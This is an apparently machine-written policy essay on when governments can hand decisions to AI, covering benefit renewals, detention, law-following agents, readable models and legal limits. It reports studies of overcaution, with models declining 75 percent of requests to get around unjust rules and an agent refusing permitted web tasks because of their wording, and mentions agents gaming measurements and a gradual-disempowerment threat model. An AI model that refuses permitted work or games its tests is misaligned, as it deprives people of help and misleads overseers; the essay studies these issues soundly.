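### A renewal, an air quality limit and a detention

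Suppose Joan's benefit comes up for renewal, and the test is whether she still has the injury, still lives in the country and hasn't gone back to work. This is mass adjudication, and it does well on most of the criteria. But while the agency loses some money if software wrongly renews the benefit, Joan may lose her home if it wrongly stops it. The agency could therefore let the software renew benefits but not stop them, much as the VA's system can grant survivors' claims and sends the rest to staff. If the software renews 85,000 of 100,000 benefits, officials would need 10,000 hours to check the other 15,000 at 40 minutes each, compared with about 67,000 hours to check them all. Officials would have to decide each of those 15,000 cases themselves, without assuming that a benefit should stop because the software didn't renew it.

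An air quality limit is harder to classify. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency lowered its annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. AI could do much of the preparation for such a change, including sorting public comments and summarising medical studies. Suppose it estimates that a further cut to 8 would prevent between 500 and 3,000 deaths a year. The law requires "an adequate margin of safety", and no estimate can determine how much margin is adequate. Someone who answers to an elected government should decide how cautious to be. Because one rule can involve both science and values, it is more useful to split the decision into parts than to classify it as a whole.

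Caputo's three kinds are a poor guide to detention because they don't take account of how much a person stands to lose. A judge who decides whether to jail a man before his burglary trial is applying the law to one case, as a benefits official does. A model might correctly predict that 20 percent of people like him will miss their court date. But if the judge jails 100 such people, 80 of them would have come back. Deciding whether that is acceptable means choosing between values. The man also needs to be able to tell someone with the power to release him that he missed his last hearing because he was in hospital. The agency can pay Joan what it owes her, but nobody can give the man back his weeks in jail. The criteria should therefore also include whether a mistake can be undone.

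### Legitimacy, mercy and responsibility

Citizens put up with decisions they dislike partly because they can trace them to someone they elected, which is one reason to reserve decisions for people. Henderson and Scrimgeour (2026) warn of "post-democratic drift" in *Algorithmic Government*, a discussion paper from New Zealand. They use the term for a situation in which elections continue but real authority moves quietly to opaque systems. This argument is strong for choices between values but weaker for Joan's renewal, because a parliament can authorise software to renew benefits just as it authorises a clerk. Henderson and Scrimgeour also cite a European analysis of 250 public-sector uses of AI, in which relatively few helped with policy decisions, so any such drift is probably at an early stage.

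An official may show mercy by looking for a lawful exception when a sensible rule would be cruel in a particular case. Language models seem to do this badly. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested seven families of models on requests for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. The models declined 75 percent of the time, even when they discussed what was wrong with the rule. This evidence is indirect because the requests came from people subject to the rules, not from officials with discretion to relax them. Human mercy is also uneven, as it was among the Dutch officials who once decided student grants case by case.

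People can also bear responsibility in a way that software can't. An official who wrongs somebody may lose their job or reputation or, in serious cases, go to prison. That risk encourages care only if the official has the time and authority to decide differently from the system, which many human reviewers lack.

Finally, an official can refuse an unlawful order or report it. On 9 November 1989 Harald Jäger, who ran passport control at a Berlin border crossing, opened the gates to a growing crowd after his superiors failed to give him clear instructions. Most officials never do anything like this. The staff who raised legal doubts about Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits were ignored, but their written warnings later became evidence of what managers had known. If software had done all the work, there might have been no such warnings.

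### States that need their citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to the state as a whole. Citizens influence a government by voting, but also because the government needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army and police. A ruler who treats people badly enough risks losing their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep states responsive. They compare a future state that needs its citizens less to today's "rentier states", which live largely on revenue from sources such as oil and so have less reason to listen to taxpayers.

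If AI did most of the work in the economy, governments might get most of their revenue from the companies that own it. If AI also ran offices and security forces, governments would need fewer people to carry out their orders. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each ministry would automate to save money and each state would worry about falling behind its rivals. In a milder version, elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to draft laws and explain what existing laws mean. In the extreme version, the state no longer has any practical reason to consider what people want.

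This argument rests on history and incentives, and no one has measured such a trend. Norway has a large oil income and is still a democracy, so the need for taxpayers can't be the only thing that keeps a government responsive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That may not hold if the same changes damage the institutions that AI progress depends on.

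Even so, Kulveit and colleagues identify a problem that Caputo's criteria can't detect, because those criteria consider one task at a time. Renewals, fines, tax checks and border control might each pass, and the state could still end up with hardly anyone in a position to refuse. Suppose an unlawful order to cut off a minority's benefits needs the cooperation of 80 officials, and each has a 2 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is:

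1 − 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 80 percent

With five officials, it is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10 percent

The officials wouldn't act fully independently, since people who see their colleagues stay silent may do the same. But the number of people involved still matters, especially in policing, detention and the armed forces. That is a reason to keep people in some of these jobs even if software would do them slightly better.

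### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Another response is to build legal limits into the software itself. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes government work should carry out lawful instructions but refuse illegal ones, and should not use illegal means to reach a lawful goal. They call an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman", because it obeys the law mainly to keep its user out of trouble. They would base these limits on law rather than a developer's moral values, because elected legislatures make laws and courts can settle what those laws mean.

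In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. Under American law the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent in the warden's job did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent isn't a legal person, the medical staff believed the note, and the state may be immune. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that few of the scholars present disputed that the threat of lawsuits will deter governments' AI agents less than it deters human officials.

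The proposal depends on being able to tell whether an agent follows the law. O'Keefe and colleagues would test agents before the government uses them and reject those that score too low, because lawbreaking may be hard to detect later. The best available tests suggest that compliance will be hard to judge. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) asked six AI agents to copy the front pages of popular websites. On the 1,626 sites that prohibited this, five of the six almost never refrained when given a plain request. Several refrained much more often when the prompt included the site's rules.

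When the prompt told agents to ignore a site's rules, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 99.7 percent of the time on sites that prohibited copying and 98.5 percent of the time on 269 sites that did not. It was apparently reacting to the wording of the request rather than the site's rules. A government test that used only unlawful orders would give such an agent a nearly perfect score, even though it might refuse lawful orders too. The study tested early-2026 models on website terms, so its results may not apply to later models or to constitutional limits. The 180 people in the same study complied about as often as the agents and refused permitted requests much more often, so human judgement was no better here.

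Other tests also have gaps. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) checks whether agents break EU law in response to harmless requests, but it does not cover tasks with several steps, and a serious abuse might consist of many steps that each look lawful. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that agents often find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without achieving what it was meant to measure. The law may also be inadequate, since *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that an action can be harmless when a person does it and harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, an agent that remembers every number plate in the country threatens privacy in a way that a police officer who remembers a few does not.

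The version tested also has to be the version in use. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's published constitution compares Claude's right to refuse with that of a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters, but that it does not govern the version of Claude deployed to the American military.

Neither the agency that will use an AI agent nor the company selling it should have the final say on whether the agent passes tests of refusing unlawful orders. An outside body that reports to a legislature or a court could write secret tests that mix lawful and unlawful orders, and repeat them after every update. Governments may resist, since Claude's built-in refusals already counted against Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. A refusal based on a statute is easier to defend than one based on a company's terms, but officials who want obedience will object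 to both. Until such tests exist and work, a good score isn't enough reason to remove the last person who could refuse an unlawful order.

### How well people decide

The case against reserving decisions for human officials starts with how inconsistent their decisions can be. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared asylum decisions by American officials and judges. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. Differences between the cases can hardly explain a gap that large. Each judge could give reasons for each decision, so an applicant who read only their own ruling could not tell how much the choice of judge mattered.

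A study of bail decisions found something similar. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on New York City cases to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. They calculated that following the model could cut missed appearances by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing missed appearances. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, so the researchers relied on differences between strict and lenient judges who had received similar cases.

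These were simulations, and real courts have gained less. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that releases rose only slightly after Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score, and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. The score was simpler than the New York model, and judges remained free to ignore it. Restricting that freedom, as a supporter of automation might suggest, would also remove judges' power to listen to the man who had been in hospital.

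Refusing a better system also harms people, though they are harder to identify. Suppose officials at Joan's agency get 5 percent of 200,000 claims a year wrong, and a well-tested system would get 3 percent wrong. Each year of delay causes 4,000 extra mistakes. In *The Automated State*, Engstrom (2024) argues that critics keep retelling the worst cases, such as MiDAS, although AI can correct error and bias as well as cause them. He adds that much government opacity is a deliberate legal choice. American courts, for example, generally don't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. He also fears that new procedures could weaken a government that is already risk-averse.

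Officials should have to meet the same standard as software, but consistency is valuable only if the rule is good. A program that copied the strict Miami judge would apply the same rule to every Colombian applicant and refuse 95 percent of them. With human judges, some applicants would at least have a chance before a different judge, and researchers could see from the disagreement that something was wrong. The best use of these findings may be to measure human decisions the same way as automated ones and show officials how far their decisions differ from their colleagues'.

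### Requiring a model that people can read

A government could accept automation but insist on models simple enough to understand. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions nobody should use an opaque model if a readable one performs as well. She objected to building an opaque model and then explaining it with a second one, because the explanation can be wrong. Her best-known example competes with COMPAS, the secret score in the Loomis case. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if they are:

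- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. Anyone reading them can also see that the model treats young men more harshly than young women, and can object to that difference.

Later tests mostly support her view for data that fit in a table. Jongbin Jung and colleagues found in 2020 that a bail checklist using only a defendant's age and number of missed court dates did about as well as a complex model with far more information. Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared readable and opaque models on 20 standard datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But we can infer little from this about images or long texts, such as Joan's medical letters, which no checklist can read.

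Readability may also help people less than Rudin hoped. Andrew Bell and colleagues (2022) tested models in two areas of public policy and found that people sometimes understood opaque models with explanations as well as they understood readable ones. In a 2021 experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at. But these experiments tested individual users. A lawyer or auditor who has weeks to study one model for thousands of claimants is in a better position and has more to gain from being able to read it.

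A slightly less accurate readable model can still leave fewer people with a wrong decision. Suppose an opaque model makes 10,000 mistakes a year and appeals correct 10 percent of them. A readable model makes 12,000, but claimants can see what went wrong, and appeals correct 30 percent:

10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000 left uncorrected

12,000 × 0.7 = 8,400 left uncorrected

If appeals corrected only 20 percent of the mistakes, 9,600 would remain and the opaque model would be better. An agency should therefore measure how many mistakes people correct, as well as how many the model makes.

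For Joan's claim, the agency could combine the two approaches. A language model could find the date of her injury and show the line in the letter where it appears. A readable score could then use that date. Nobody would fully understand how the language model found the date, but Joan could check it against the letter. The state could require readable models for the decision and allow opaque ones only to prepare facts that a person can confirm.

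### What the law already reserves

Existing rules put the limit in different places:

| Rule | What it forbids or reserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| German administrative procedure law | Full automation only where a law allows it and officials have no discretion | Parliament can remove the discretion |
| French Constitutional Council ruling, 2018 | An algorithm that revises its own rules unchecked can't be the sole basis for a decision about a person | Doesn't cover a learned model that stays fixed |
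| Canadian directive on automated decisions | A person makes the final decision if the likely impact is high | The department assesses the impact itself |
| EU AI Act | Bans some uses, including predicting crime from a personality profile alone and most live facial recognition by police in public | Has exceptions, and excludes defence and national security |
| US–China statement, 2024 | People keep control over the use of nuclear weapons | Nobody inspects compliance |

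The German rule comes closest to protecting mercy, because it reserves for officials exactly those decisions in which they have discretion. It also requires a law before an agency automates decisions. A similar rule in Australia might have forced ministers to defend Robodebt's income averaging in parliament, where someone could have asked about workers with irregular earnings.

Like Article 22 of the GDPR, the Canadian rule depends for its value on what the person making the final decision actually does. Bans are easier to enforce, because an inspector can find out whether the police are running live facial recognition in a station, but would have to test an official's work to learn whether the official did more than approve the system's output. However, a ban also rules out good uses that nobody had thought of when the legislature passed it. Bans therefore suit uses that would be dangerous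 even if the system worked perfectly, such as tracking everyone who attends a protest. When the main worry is that a system makes mistakes, a legislature could instead forbid its use until an outside tester has shown that it does better than officials, including for small groups such as people with spinal injuries.

### The dispute among AI companies

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Axios, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), reported that some Anthropic employees expect people to do this and believe they often should. Axios also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive,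 Sam Altman, both spoke in favour of human control without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called Axios's portrayal of his views "absurd" and said that AI should remain under democratic control, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished between AI that governs a society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its story. The companies are competitors, so each has a commercial reason to present itself as the one that keeps people in charge.

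Amodei's distinction is clear for a self-driving car, but much of government falls between his two categories. Renewing Joan's benefit and estimating whether a man will return for his trial are both tasks, but a state governs people largely through millions of such tasks. A legislature that accepts his distinction would still have to decide who may stop Joan's payments and who may keep the man in jail.
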